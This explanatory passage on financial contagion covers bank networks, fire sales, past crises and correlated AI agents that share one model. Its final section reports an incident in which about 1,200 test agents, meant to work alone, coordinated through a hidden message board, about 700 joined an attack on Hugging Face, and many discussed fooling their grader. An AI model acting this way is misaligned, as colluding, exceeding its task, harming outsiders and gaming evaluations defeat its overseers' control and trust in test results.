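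Anand and colleagues applied the model to six banks that all had the average capital and loans of Canada's six largest and differed only in how easily they could repay lenders. In a severe scenario, each had a 47 percent risk of failing from its own losses. One bank, with a λ of 1.07, could have repaid slightly more than all its maturing loans, so its own condition would not have caused a run, but news of other failures added 19.2 percentage points to its risk. Two banks with a λ of about 1.4 faced no added risk until the team lowered their λ to 1.07, which added 22.6 and 19.7 points. The sizes of these increases are uncertain because the team set the sale prices by judgment, which they call "very much an art form". The pattern is more informative because it shows that a bank that looks safe when examined alone may still be vulnerable to news about others.

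Good news can work the same way. Anand and colleagues cite the American stress test results of May 2009, which helped restore confidence in the banks.

The global-games result depends on lenders having different information. If all thirty read the same exact public figure for A's loss, the lender at the cutoff no longer has to guess what the others have seen, and both outcomes are possible again for any loss between 2.5 and 20. Lenders whose agents run on the same AI model and read the same reports may be close to this case.

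### When firms don't know the network

A firm may know who owes it money without knowing who owes money to its debtors. In *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (2013), the economists Ricardo Caballero and Alp Simsek studied what firms do in this situation. The ring of six firms, each with a buffer of 10, illustrates the idea.

If one firm loses 29, it and its creditor default, and the creditor's own creditor loses 9 but survives. The three firms that have no direct dealings with the first one are safe wherever they are in the ring. If the loss is 31, the creditor's own creditor defaults too. None of the three knows whether it is that firm, so if each prepares for the worst, all three hoard cash or sell assets. The larger loss causes only one more default, but it raises the number of firms taking precautions from zero to three.

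In Caballero and Simsek's model, healthy banks that might have bought cheap assets sell or hold on to their cash instead. With so few buyers, prices can then collapse after a fairly small additional loss. This result depends on firms acting on the worst case. A firm that weighed the odds would see a one-in-three chance of being the next to default and might wait. If the three firms knew who owed whom, two of them would know they were safe and could buy.

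### Whether to rescue a debtor or forgive a debt

In the original ring, a loss of 21 leaves A 1 short of the 30 it owes B. If A defaults and this destroys 20 percent of its assets, B loses 6.8. B can instead forgive 1 of the debt, in which case A pays 29, nobody defaults, and B loses only 1. A model without this option overstates B's loss by 5.8.

The motive for a rescue comes from the default costs. *Failure and rescue in an interbank network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) points out that solvent banks have no incentive to rescue failing ones if default destroys no value. B would then receive 29 with or without a rescue.

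After a larger loss, the firm that can arrange a rescue may not be the one that benefits. If A loses 36, it has 14 left, and without a rescue, default costs leave C with a loss of 7.04. B could prevent A's default by reducing its claim on A to 14, but B's owners would still have nothing, because B would have 19 against a debt of 20. C could offer to reduce its claim on B to 18 if B rescues A. B's owners would then keep 1, and C would lose 2 instead of 7.04. This deal requires C to know about A's trouble and have time to negotiate.

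Lenders face a further problem when they share a debtor. Suppose A has 24 and owes B and D 15 each, and each lender can forgive 3.

| | D forgives 3 | D forgives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **B forgives 3** | B: 12, D: 12 | B: 8.5, D: 10.7 |
| **B forgives nothing** | B: 10.7, D: 8.5 | B: 9.6, D: 9.6 |

If both lenders forgive part of their claims, A avoids default and pays out all 24. If only one does, A still defaults and that lender has given up part of its claim for nothing. There are two equilibria, one where both forgive and one where both refuse, so the lenders can receive either 24 or 19.2 with the same debts and the same loss.

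Credit default swaps, a form of insurance that pays out if a third firm defaults, can make cooperation harder because some banks gain from another's failure. *Network-Aware Strategies in Financial Systems* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2020) includes these contracts and shows that two lenders deciding whether to cancel a debt can face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both agreed than if both refused.

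In *Forgiving Debt in Financial Network Games*, Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Zhou (2022) study lenders that can cancel whole debts to increase their total assets. A lender gains from this only if the money can reach it by another route, so in a ring no lender gains. They prove that in other networks with default costs, a cancellation that doesn't hurt the lender doesn't hurt any other bank. Even the worst equilibrium can clear far more debt than the original network does.

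But an equilibrium may not exist. In one example, default destroys three-quarters of a firm's assets, and two lenders each have total assets of 0.4. The first cancels its claim, which raises its assets to 0.89. The second then cancels its own, which raises its assets from 0.44 to 4. The first can then raise its assets to 1.11 by restoring its claim, but this leaves the second with 0.22, so the second restores its claim too. Both are back at 0.4, and the cycle can start again. Real lenders can rarely restore a debt they have forgiven, so the cycle is better read as a sign that the model can't predict who will forgive.

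Firms also choose differently when they expect public help. *Bail-ins and Bail-outs* (Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz, 2021) models a negotiation in which a regulator asks creditors to fund a rescue, called a bail-in, and can use public money if they refuse. Creditors contribute only if they believe the regulator would otherwise let the debtor fail. When A is 1 short, a public gift of 1 would prevent the destruction of 5.8. B can see that the regulator would probably pay, so it may refuse to forgive even 1.

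Bernard and colleagues find that sparse networks have an advantage after a large shock because failures do less damage in them, which makes the threat not to help more credible. Creditors are also less able to rely on others to pay for a rescue. In models without rescues, by contrast, dense links help by spreading moderate losses. According to the survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), which summarizes an earlier version of this work, a large enough shock to a connected system makes intervention so attractive to the regulator that no bail-in is possible.

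Leaving out choice can therefore overstate risk as well as understate it. A fixed-link model with default costs overstates risk if lenders have the time and the incentive to renegotiate, and understates it if they are likely to run. An AI agent authorized to withdraw loans but not to forgive them would make runs more likely.

### Links that change during the crisis

Forgiving a debt removes a link, but firms can also add links. In the example with due dates, B needs 15 from noon until evening. If D lends it the money, the loan adds a link that wasn't in the debt table, and B can pay on time. If D had promised B a credit line but cuts it after hearing a rumor, B misses the payment even though nobody has suffered a loss.

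An analysis based on earlier debts therefore misses both new loans and withdrawn ones. Running the analysis after lenders have called in their loans can also mislead. When C called in its 20 from B, and B called in 15 from A, the forced sale cost C 2.25. Afterward B owed C nothing and A owed B only 15. A contagion model run on these smaller debts would show less danger, partly because some of the harm had already happened.

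Firms can also choose to reduce their links. In the ring, A, B and C could each cancel 10 of the debt they are owed, so that A owes B 20, B owes C 10 and C owes nothing. Kanellopoulos and colleagues call this portfolio compression and note that every firm in the loop must approve. If A then loses 36 and default destroys 20 percent of a firm's assets, C loses 3.44 instead of 7.04, because less money passes through the failing firms. All three can agree at no cost before the shock, but afterward the owners of A and B have nothing to gain, so C may struggle to get their consent.

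Banks can also form new links to exploit a rescue. *Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a central bank is known to choose the cheapest effective bailout. Two banks sign a new debt contract that makes it more expensive to rescue one of them directly, so the central bank rescues a different bank. Both signers gain at the central bank's expense.

### Is equilibrium a sound assumption in a crisis?

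The assumption of equilibrium is most convincing when firms have faced a situation many times. Banks that exchange payments every day can learn when others usually pay. In a crisis, firms may have to act once, quickly, and with little idea of what the others know.

Firms may also be unable to calculate their best choice. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that finding one firm's best payment order, given everyone else's, is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every large network. A central authority that directed all insolvent firms' payments, however, could compute the best overall outcome efficiently. These results favor central settlement and weaken the assumption that separate firms will find an equilibrium on their own.

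Aymanns and colleagues worry that rationality and equilibrium are too strong as assumptions, particularly in a crisis, and that equilibrium models can usually be solved only with few kinds of firms and few time periods. But they regard these models as complements to simulations with fixed rules. Equilibrium models are useful for finding which outcomes could sustain themselves, but much weaker at forecasting what firms will do in the first hours of a crisis.

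The main alternative assumes that firms reason only a few steps ahead. A firm at step 0 follows a simple rule, a firm at step 1 responds to that rule, a firm at step 2 responds to firms at step 1, and so on. In a 1995 experiment by Rosemarie Nagel, people chose a number from 0 to 100 and tried to come closest to two-thirds of the average. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, but the average first choice was about 37, and most people seemed to reason only one or two steps.

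The security that A and C both hold shows why the number of steps matters. A's lenders force it to sell once the price has fallen by 12.5 percent. Suppose each firm wants to sell 2.5 percentage points before it expects the other to.

| Steps of reasoning | Firm | Sells after a price fall of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A follows its loan contract | 12.5% |
| 1 | C expects A to follow its contract | 10% |
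| 2 | A expects C to sell at 10% | 7.5% |
| 3 | C expects A to sell at 7.5% | 5% |
| Unlimited | Both | 0% |

If the price falls by 8 percent and A uses no steps while C uses one, neither firm sells. If A uses two, it sells, although the contract and the shock are the same. In an equilibrium model, both would sell at once.

Adding more steps doesn't always make trouble start earlier. In the run on A, if lenders at step 0 wait after a loss of 5, lenders at step 1 expect no run and also wait, and so do lenders at every later step. If all lenders at step 0 withdraw when they see a bad headline, lenders at every later step withdraw too. In both cases, the analyst needs to know the starting rule more than the number of steps.

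Both are hard to observe in firms run by people. Researchers can at least estimate them for AI agents by having the same agent repeatedly play a redemption game, in which investors choose whether to withdraw, and varying what it is told about the other investors.

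## Checking the assumptions against past crises

Analysts who build a contagion model assume that the damage comes from debts, forced sales or fear, and they have to compare the model with an actual crisis to test that assumption. The comparison is difficult because different mechanisms can produce the same losses.

Suppose bank A fails, and bank B, which lent money to A, loses a tenth of its deposits within a week. B's depositors may have left because B lost money on the loan. They may also have left because B holds the same kind of property loans as A, in which case they would have run even if B had never dealt with A. Firms often lend to others in the same region or business, so a failed firm's lenders may well resemble it.

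In this invented example, twenty banks lose deposits after A fails.

| | Lent to A | Did not lend to A |
|---|---|---|
| Holds property loans | 9 banks, each loses 10% | 1 bank, loses 9% |
| Holds no property loans | 1 bank, loses 5% | 9 banks, each loses 4% |

The lenders lost 9.5 percent on average and the others 4.5 percent, a difference of 5 percentage points. When the analyst compares only banks with the same kind of loans, the link adds 1 point to the loss. The other 4 points come from the property loans. If all the lenders had held property loans and no other bank had, the analyst couldn't have separated the two causes.

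Researchers deal with this in three ways. They look for a shock that other firms don't share, such as fraud at one bank. They measure the links before the shock, since firms change them during a crisis. They also compare the change at exposed firms with the change at similar unexposed firms over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

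### Runs with and without a debt behind them

Iyer and Peydró-Alcalde (2006), in *Interbank Contagion*, studied the failure of a large Indian bank, using detailed data on how much other banks stood to lose on their claims on it. Fraud caused the failure, so it was weak evidence that other banks had made bad loans.

Depositors withdrew more from banks with larger exposures. Banks that got more of their deposits from other banks had much heavier runs, but only if their exposure was high enough. The published version, *Interbank Contagion at Work* (2011), reports that the effect was stronger at financially weak banks and that links among the surviving banks spread the damage further.

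The links and the depositors' reaction therefore worked together. A clearing model with the same data would probably have picked out the banks most at risk, but it would have counted only unpaid debts and missed the withdrawals. A failure caused by fraud isn't a perfect test, because depositors may have suspected the failed bank's closest partners of fraud too. If they did, some of the effect of exposure was an effect of perceived similarity.

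In March 2023, depositors ran on American banks after Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used Fedwire payments to identify which banks had runs. For each of 663 banks, they compared daily net payments with the bank's average over the previous year and divided the difference by the standard deviation, which measures the usual day-to-day variation. If a bank's net payments average zero with a standard deviation of $20 million, a net outflow of $120 million scores −6. They counted a score below −5 between March 9 and 14 as a run, unless the bank had also scored below −5 on a day in the previous year.

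By this measure, 22 banks had a run, although only two banks failed during those days. The value of payments leaving the 22 banks at least tripled, while the number of payments rose by only about 20 percent, so a few large depositors must have moved most of the money.

Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to have a run, but many banks with worse figures had none. Having publicly traded shares strongly predicted a run, and most of the money withdrawn on March 10 left after regulators announced Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that public signals helped depositors coordinate. This seems plausible because listing its shares doesn't make a bank weaker, but listed banks may also attract depositors who react faster. In a 2026 revision, they still find that both financial weakness and coordination played a role.

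A fixed-link model would have started from what Silicon Valley Bank owed other banks. It would have missed these runs, because depositors can withdraw from a bank that has no claim on the failed one. Using share prices in place of links would have worked poorly, since only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20 percent had a run.

The payment data also show a reaction to the runs themselves. On March 13, the largest banks sent about 30 percent less to banks that had runs that day, but they didn't reduce their payments to other banks. They had received much of the withdrawn money, so they could see which banks were losing it. A hoarding rule that cuts payments to everyone would have missed this selectivity. But the data don't identify the customers behind the payments, so some of the reduction may have come from cautious customers rather than the banks themselves.

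### Losses among funds that owed each other nothing

Quantitative hedge funds choose shares with statistical rules. Many buy shares that look cheap and short those that look expensive, which means they borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. To close these positions, a fund sells the first group and buys back the second. If this lowers the price of the first group by 2 percent and raises the price of the second by 2 percent, a similar fund with 100 in each group loses 4, even though the average share price hasn't changed.

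In the week of August 6, 2007, several quantitative funds had unprecedented losses. *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, by Khandani and Lo, quotes Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo tested whether funds with similar portfolios had sold together. They simulated portfolios based on five common valuation rules and found signs that funds began closing such positions in July and continued until the end of the year.

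With transaction data, Khandani and Lo could date two bursts of selling more precisely. The first lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on August 1, and the second from the market's opening on August 6 until 1 p.m. They also simulated a simple market maker, a trader that buys what others are selling and profits if the price recovers, and found that it lost money that week. They suggest that real market makers began to pull back on August 8.

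A model of debts would have contained no links between these funds, so it would have predicted no contagion. A fire-sale model with shared holdings would have done better, provided the analyst knew the funds' positions. But if it kept the effect of sales on prices constant, it would not have captured the market makers' withdrawal.

This omission can greatly change the estimated price fall. In the earlier example with A and C, each sale of 1 lowered the price by 1 percent, and selling almost tripled the first price fall. If buyers retreat and each sale of 1 lowers the price by 1.5 percent, the formula multiplies the first fall by 100. In practice, the firms would run out of assets to sell before the price fell that far.

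The evidence for coordinated selling is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation a conjecture. Bad news about cheap shares could also have hurt all the funds at once. The timing favors coordinated selling, because news about companies' long-run value would be less likely to cause selling that stops after 45 minutes.

### What happened when a technology supplier went offline

Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, studied an attack on a technology company that connected more than 50 banks and other institutions to Fedwire. The company took its systems offline, and the outage lasted several days. The paper doesn't name the company or give the date.

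To isolate the effect, the study compared payments from the company's customers with payments from other banks to the same recipients on the same day. The value of the customers' payments fell by 46 percent relative to the other banks' payments on the first day, and by 18 percent on the last. These customers normally sent 0.7 percent of all Fedwire payments by value, so the first-day disruption was about 0.32 percent of the total. Without any fallback, the disruption would have been the full 0.7 percent.

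The estimate depends somewhat on the method. The customers' total payments fell by 72 percent compared with the same day a week earlier, which would put the disruption at about 0.5 percent. Other causes may account for part of that larger drop.

The fallbacks were slow. Customers could enter payments on a website or phone them in, usually with a limit of three per call. Only 74 percent sent any payment on the first day, compared with the usual 93 percent. But they sent larger payments as the day went on, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening. Keeping a second supplier in reserve wasn't practical, because rival systems were expensive and incompatible.

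The outage then affected banks that didn't use the company. Kotidis and Schreft measured each bank's exposure as the share of its incoming payments that came from the company's customers in the weeks before the attack. On the first day, a 1 percent increase in exposure went with a 0.7 percent fall in payments received from those customers. Small exposed banks were more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve, some larger ones borrowed in the market, and the largest drew on their reserves. By also sending payments in the evening, exposed banks avoided a statistically significant fall in the payments they made, and the disruption largely did not spread further.

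A table of debts would have shown nothing, because the supplier owed the banks no money. A model of payments, in which each bank passes on any shortfall, would have identified the exposed banks but overstated the damage by omitting reactions to the disruption. The switch to other routes more than halved the initial disruption, and borrowing and late payments then contained it.

The healthy banks didn't begin the general hoarding that Eisenbach and colleagues simulated. This is only weak evidence about a larger attack, since the largest US banks weren't customers and ten banks send 60 percent of Fedwire payments. It is also unclear whether size helped customers cope. The 2023 version of Kotidis and Schreft's paper found almost no effect of size, but the abstract of the 2025 journal version reports that large banks performed better.

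### Which selling rule best predicted bank failures

Ramadiah, Fricke and Caccioli (2020), in *Backtesting macroprudential stress tests*, a discussion paper from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, checked fire-sale rules against the failures that followed the 2008 crisis. They used a single formula to combine Greenwood and colleagues' ratio rule with a rule under which banks sell only after defaulting. A bank that hasn't defaulted sells the amount the ratio rule requires, multiplied by

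e^(γ(φ − φ*))

where φ is its loss as a share of its assets and φ* is the loss that would use up its buffer. A higher γ makes the bank wait longer before selling much. For example, a bank with assets of 100 and a buffer of 10 loses 5.

| γ | Amount sold |
|---|---|
| 0 (return to the original ratio) | 45 |
| 10 | 27 |
| 20 | 17 |
| No limit (sell only after default) | 0 |

The data covered 7,783 US commercial banks at the end of 2007, of which 306 later failed. The team cut the value of one type of asset at a time, simulated a round of selling, and compared the banks that failed in the model with those that failed in reality. They scored each version of the model by the share of actual failures it caught minus the share of surviving banks it wrongly flagged. Random guessing scores about 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

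No rule was best everywhere.

| Initial fall in asset value | Moderate price effect of sales | Strong price effect of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Return to the original ratio | Return to the original ratio |
| Moderate | Mixed results | Sell only after default |
| Large | Sell only after default | Sell only after default |

When sales barely moved prices, the rules performed about equally. After a small shock, a model predicts failures only if banks sell a lot. After a larger shock, the ratio rule produces too many false alarms. The best rule therefore performs well partly because it makes up for the assumed size of the shock, so its success is limited evidence of how banks actually sold.

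For some combinations of shock and price effect, the best rules scored above 0.4. A model that catches 70 percent of failures and wrongly flags 30 percent of survivors scores 0.4. Such a model would flag about 2,460 of these banks, only 214 of which failed. The team's model also predicted well only when they chose the right asset to shock. Construction and land loans worked best, followed by loans on commercial property, and most other assets gave results no better than chance.

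The network model usually beat a simple regression that used only each bank's size and its ratio of assets to net worth. But when Ramadiah and colleagues added the share of each asset in a bank's portfolio, the regression did better, even though it didn't model selling. They object that the regression was fitted to the same failures it was predicting and would predict the same banks after any shock. The objection is fair, but they also used those failures to choose the most relevant assets for the network model.

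Similar banks with many construction loans may have failed together because borrowers stopped repaying, whether or not anyone sold assets. A fixed-link model of interbank debts would have missed these failures unless the analyst first entered the losses on property loans. Simulating asset sales in the network model did identify failures that the initial losses alone had missed, so sales may have contributed to the failures, but the test can't show how much.

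The bank runs of 2023 test more directly whether banks sell under pressure. In the week to March 15, deposits at the median bank that suffered a run fell by 4.0 percent of assets, and its borrowing rose by 4.5 percent. Cipriani and colleagues found no material change in these banks' securities holdings. A rule that made banks sell securities to replace lost deposits would have been wrong, though the banks could avoid selling only because others were willing to lend to them.

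### Do rescues hide the danger of links?

That lending supports the view that small losses from interbank debts don't prove links are harmless, because governments and central banks often step in before defaults can spread. In the rescue example, a public gift of 1 to A would spare B a loss of 6.8, so that loss would not appear in later data.

The reply is right about observed crises, but it is much weaker against simulations of default on interbank data. These simulations leave out rescues, and most still find few cascades. The reply also can't show that links are dangerous, because we would expect a small observed loss both from a harmless link and from a dangerous one when a rescue succeeds.

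Older crises give some idea of what happens with less public help. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to find reports of 3,984 runs on US banks in newspapers from 1863 to 1934. A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, but most runs did not end in failure. Among the financially weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent failed after a run, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom did.

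They also tried to separate fear from shared losses. Banks were less likely to fail when a run followed other runs in the same city, and more likely to fail when it followed a rise in local business failures. Newspapers blamed misinformation or confusion in 53 cases. Only about six of those banks (11 percent) failed, and the ones that did tended to be weak or fraudulent.

This is fairly good evidence that fear alone seldom destroyed a strong bank, even without modern rescues. But private help was common. Correia and colleagues report that local clearinghouses (associations of banks) lent money or examined the bank in 11 percent of runs. In 28 percent of runs without a failure, the bank temporarily stopped paying out. An analyst should therefore treat help as one of the reactions and run the model with and without it, as Kotidis and Schreft did when they compared 0.32 percent with 0.7 percent.

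### What these crises can say about AI agents

The events of 2007 suggest that firms with similar trading rules can hurt one another even if they owe each other nothing, and there is little reason to expect AI agents to be different. The cyberattack is useful evidence about an outage at an AI supplier, but less useful about a faulty update, because everyone can see that a service is offline, while agents running a faulty model might keep sending payments. The banks' fallback also depended on staff who could enter payments by hand, and a firm that has handed this work to agents may no longer have such staff.

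Past crises also suggest how quickly banks can lose assets. In 2023, some lost 10 percent in a day. Agents that can move money without approval could probably act at least as fast, though only during the payment system's hours.

None of these crises, however, involved many firms using the same decision procedure. Banks that lost incoming payments in the cyberattack found money in different ways, and in 2023 many weak banks kept their depositors. The funds of 2007 are the closest precedent, but they were separate firms with similar portfolios, and nothing suggests that one program made their decisions. This variety may have limited the damage, but we can't tell from the data how much worse a crisis would be without it. An analyst can use the 2023 payments to measure how much money left 22 banks, but not how many banks would have had runs if every large depositor had asked the same AI model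 whether to withdraw.

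## Modeling a strategy change by many agents on one AI model

To estimate how many depositors would run if they all asked the same AI model, an analyst has to describe how their decisions are correlated. A table of debts doesn't show this. The agents of firms A, B and C could all stop paying on the same morning even if the firms owed each other nothing and no agent knew what the others were doing.

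### Three ways to change course together

Suppose three firms each have an agent that reads the news, scores the danger of a payment crisis from 0 to 1, and holds back its firm's payments if the score is above 0.5, its decision boundary. Agents built on the same model tend to give the same news report similar scores, so all three pay if they score it 0.48 and hold back if they score it 0.52.

In a hypothetical group of fifty firms, the agents run on many different models, and their boundaries are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. When the score rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the share of firms that hold back rises from 45 to 55 percent. In a second group of fifty, every agent runs on the same model and has a boundary of 0.5, so the same rise in the score takes the share from zero to 100 percent. A supervisor who watched only payments would get no warning in the second group, because every firm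 would still be paying at 0.48.

The supplier can also move the boundary. If M releases an update that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.45, a score of 0.48, which was below the old boundary, now stops all three firms' payments. Nothing in the news or the firms' accounts would explain the change.

The third way is for agents to read one another's output. B's agent scores the danger at 0.48, reads that A's agent is holding back, and raises its score to 0.55. This needs a channel for messages but no debt, and how far it spreads depends on the outbreak threshold. Interacting agents can also settle on shared conventions without central coordination, as language models did in a 2025 study by Ashery and colleagues cited in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026).

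Real agents on one model won't match this closely. They see different accounts and follow different instructions, and a language model's output is usually partly random, so two copies can answer the same question differently.

### What happens when agents hold back payments

In the three-firm example, suppose no firm has lost anything, but each agent withholds all of its firm's payments with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays what it can. The analyst lists the eight possible combinations of decisions and runs the clearing calculation for each.

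| Agents that hold back | Unpaid debt | Probability if they decide independently | Probability if they always decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.9% | 90% |
| C | 10 | 8.1% | 0% |
| B | 20 | 8.1% | 0% |
| A | 45 | 8.1% | 0% |
| B and C | 30 | 0.9% | 0% |
| A and B | 50 | 0.9% | 0% |
| A and C | 55 | 0.9% | 0% |
| All three | 60 | 0.1% | 10% |

If only A's agent holds back, for example, the unpaid debt is A's 30 plus the 15 that B then can't pay C.

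When the three agents decide independently, all of them hold back in 1 of 1,000 cases, and expected unpaid debt is 7.35. When they share a model and always decide alike, expected unpaid debt falls to 6.0, but the worst case, in which all three hold back, becomes 100 times more likely, occurring in 1 of 10 cases.

The average falls because contagion disappears. Whether the agents are independent or act alike, they choose to withhold an average of 6, or 10 percent of the 60 that the firms owe. Independent agents add another 1.35 because, 9 percent of the time, A's agent holds back and B's agent tries to pay but can't, which leaves B 15 short. This never happens if the agents act alike. An analyst who counted only the shortfalls that one firm causes at another would therefore find no contagion under the shared model and might call it safer.

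That view has some merit, because a shared model reduces the share of cases in which at least one payment fails from 27.1 percent to 10 percent. But a supervisor has more reason to worry about a day when every payment stops, because on any other day at least one of the three agents is still willing to pay. The unpaid debts are late rather than lost, so the eventual cost depends on how long the agents wait.

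Whether agents that share a model decide alike depends on where the 0.1 probability of holding back comes from. In each row below, all three agents face the same situation and each holds back 10 percent of the time overall. The correlation measures how closely two agents' decisions move together, from 0 for unrelated decisions to 1 for identical ones.

| How the shared model behaves | Correlation | All three hold back |
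|---|---|---|
| Holds back at random in 10% of cases, whatever the situation | 0 | 0.1% |
| Holds back half the time in 20% of situations, and never in others | 0.44 | 2.5% |
| Always holds back in 10% of situations, and never in others | 1 | 10% |

In the first row, the agents share a model but behave independently. An analyst who knows only that an agent holds back 10 percent of the time can't tell which row applies.

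### Why more agents don't average the risk away

Unusual decisions mostly cancel out across many independent agents, but correlation limits this. Let xᵢ be 1 if agent i holds back and 0 if it pays, so that the average of xᵢ over N agents is the share that holds back. Suppose each xᵢ has variance σ², which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 here, and each pair of agents has correlation ρ. Each pair then has covariance ρσ².

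The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances and N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by N to get an average divides its variance by N², so the variance of the average action is

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second remains because the number of pairs grows about as fast as the N² that divides it. Ross and colleagues use this formula for the part of AI traders' behavior that doesn't correct prices, and they call the second term a floor.

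The next table gives the standard deviation of the share that holds back, in percentage points around its average of 10 percent.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 20 | 30 |
| 50 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13 | 30 |

At a correlation of 0.2, increasing the number of agents from 50 to 1,000 barely reduces the variance of their average. That variance never falls below σ²/5, which is the variance of the average of five independent agents.

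The formula gives the variance but not the probability of the worst case. In the earlier table, a correlation of 0.44 went with a 2.5 percent chance that all three agents hold back. If the agents instead decided alike 44 percent of the time and independently otherwise, the correlation would be the same, but that chance would be about 4.5 percent. The floor also depends on ρ and σ², which can change. A correlation measured on quiet days may be too low for a crisis in which every agent reads the same alarming report.

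### Shared error and reasonable caution

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* summarizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that adopting one algorithm can leave everyone worse off overall, even if it beats every alternative available to each firm, because the errors then coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes errors under a shared model as perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation is the extreme case and requires similar inputs and a model that answers them the same way each time.

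Using models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that agents will act independently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses work by Bommasani and colleagues (2022) on systems that share components, and extends the concern to different models trained on the same data.

But agreement isn't always harmful. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which discusses decisions such as hiring and lending, warns against condemning monoculture based on a quick analogy with agriculture. Ross and colleagues' simulated market supports that caution. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as their share of the market grew. With neutral commentary, all their orders pushed the price in the right direction. When they made up the whole market and all read the same misleading commentary, only 42 to 68 percent of their orders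 pushed it in the right direction, depending on the model.

If the agents of A, B and C hold back because they all believe a false report about C, a more accurate model would help. But agents can also do damage together when each has judged its own firm's position correctly. In the payment game with costly collateral, for example, each bank does better by waiting, yet when both wait, each has a cost of 5 instead of 3.

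When the harm comes from firms' incentives, a more accurate model would make the same choice, and so would different models that each correctly estimated their own firm's interest. An analyst can check for this by asking whether a well-informed manager acting only for the agent's firm would have done what the agent did. If so, fixing the model won't remove the harm.

How long agents keep acting alike depends partly on how their environment responds to them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings respond to the agents' choices. The agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. In a fire sale, agents may stop acting alike because a falling price eventually gives some of them a reason to buy. Agents that hold back payments may instead keep doing so, since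 each missing payment gives the firm waiting for it another reason to hold back its own.

A payment system also needs agents to act differently from one another, because some firm has to pay first. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) distinguish the similarity agents start with from the similarity they adopt because it is rewarded. The language models they tested were worse than people at staying different when difference was rewarded.

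### Common shocks and mutual response

Nagaraj and Lee study the same problem but model the harm agents do instead of the actions they choose. They measure the risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst few percent of cases. In their example, there is a 3 percent chance of a common shock that does harm of 1 to each agent. Each agent also causes random harm of its own, averaging 0.15.

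With very many agents, the random harm averages out to 0.15 every time. Of the worst 5 cases in 100, 3 include the common shock, so the average over those 5 is 3/5 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75. In general, for a shock of size M with probability p, random harm averaging μ, and a worst share of cases s that is at least as large as p, expected shortfall settles at

Mp/s + μ

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. In simulations with up to 2,048 agents, the result settled at 0.752.

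If each agent also passes on a share λ of the others' average harm, the multiplier 1/(1 − λ) applies to this figure too. At λ = 0.6, it rises from 0.75 to 1.875.

Nagaraj and Lee note a limit of this result. Without a common shock, a constant λ of 0.6 raises average harm from 0.15 to 0.375, but in a large group harm is 0.375 every time, so the worst cases are no worse than the average. Agents that respond to each other with constant strength therefore amplify a shared risk that already exists, but they don't create one.

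This changes if agents rely on each other more under stress. Suppose every firm uses a different model and no common shock harms them directly, but λ rises from 0.1 in calm conditions to 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3 percent of the time. Average harm then rises from 0.15/0.9, or 0.167, to 0.15/0.4, or 0.375. Harm increases across the whole group at once, even though each agent's own random harm is still independent of the others'.

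| Case | Average harm | Average harm in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No common shock, λ = 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Common shock, λ = 0 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Common shock, λ = 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.875 |
| No common shock, λ = 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| No common shock, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 under stress | 0.173 | 0.292 |

The last row is their most surprising result, because the risk would remain even if every firm used a different model. With these illustrative numbers, the effect is much smaller than that of a common shock.

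Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture that no experiment has tested. An agent with little time or conflicting evidence could plausibly lean more on what others do. Firms could also plausibly prevent this through their instructions, since Nagaraj and Lee conclude from earlier herding experiments that an agent's instructions affect its λ. They suggest repeating those experiments under time pressure or with conflicting signals. If λ did not rise, the last row would no longer apply, but the two rows with a common shock still would.

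### How a plan spread among 1,200 OpenAI agents

An incident in July 2026 provides unusually detailed evidence of AI agents changing their behavior together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Some found a place where they could leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there in about five days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

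The main message board began late on July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of the early messages were questions and requests for help. By July 10, most messages were about ways to fool the program that agents believed would score their work.

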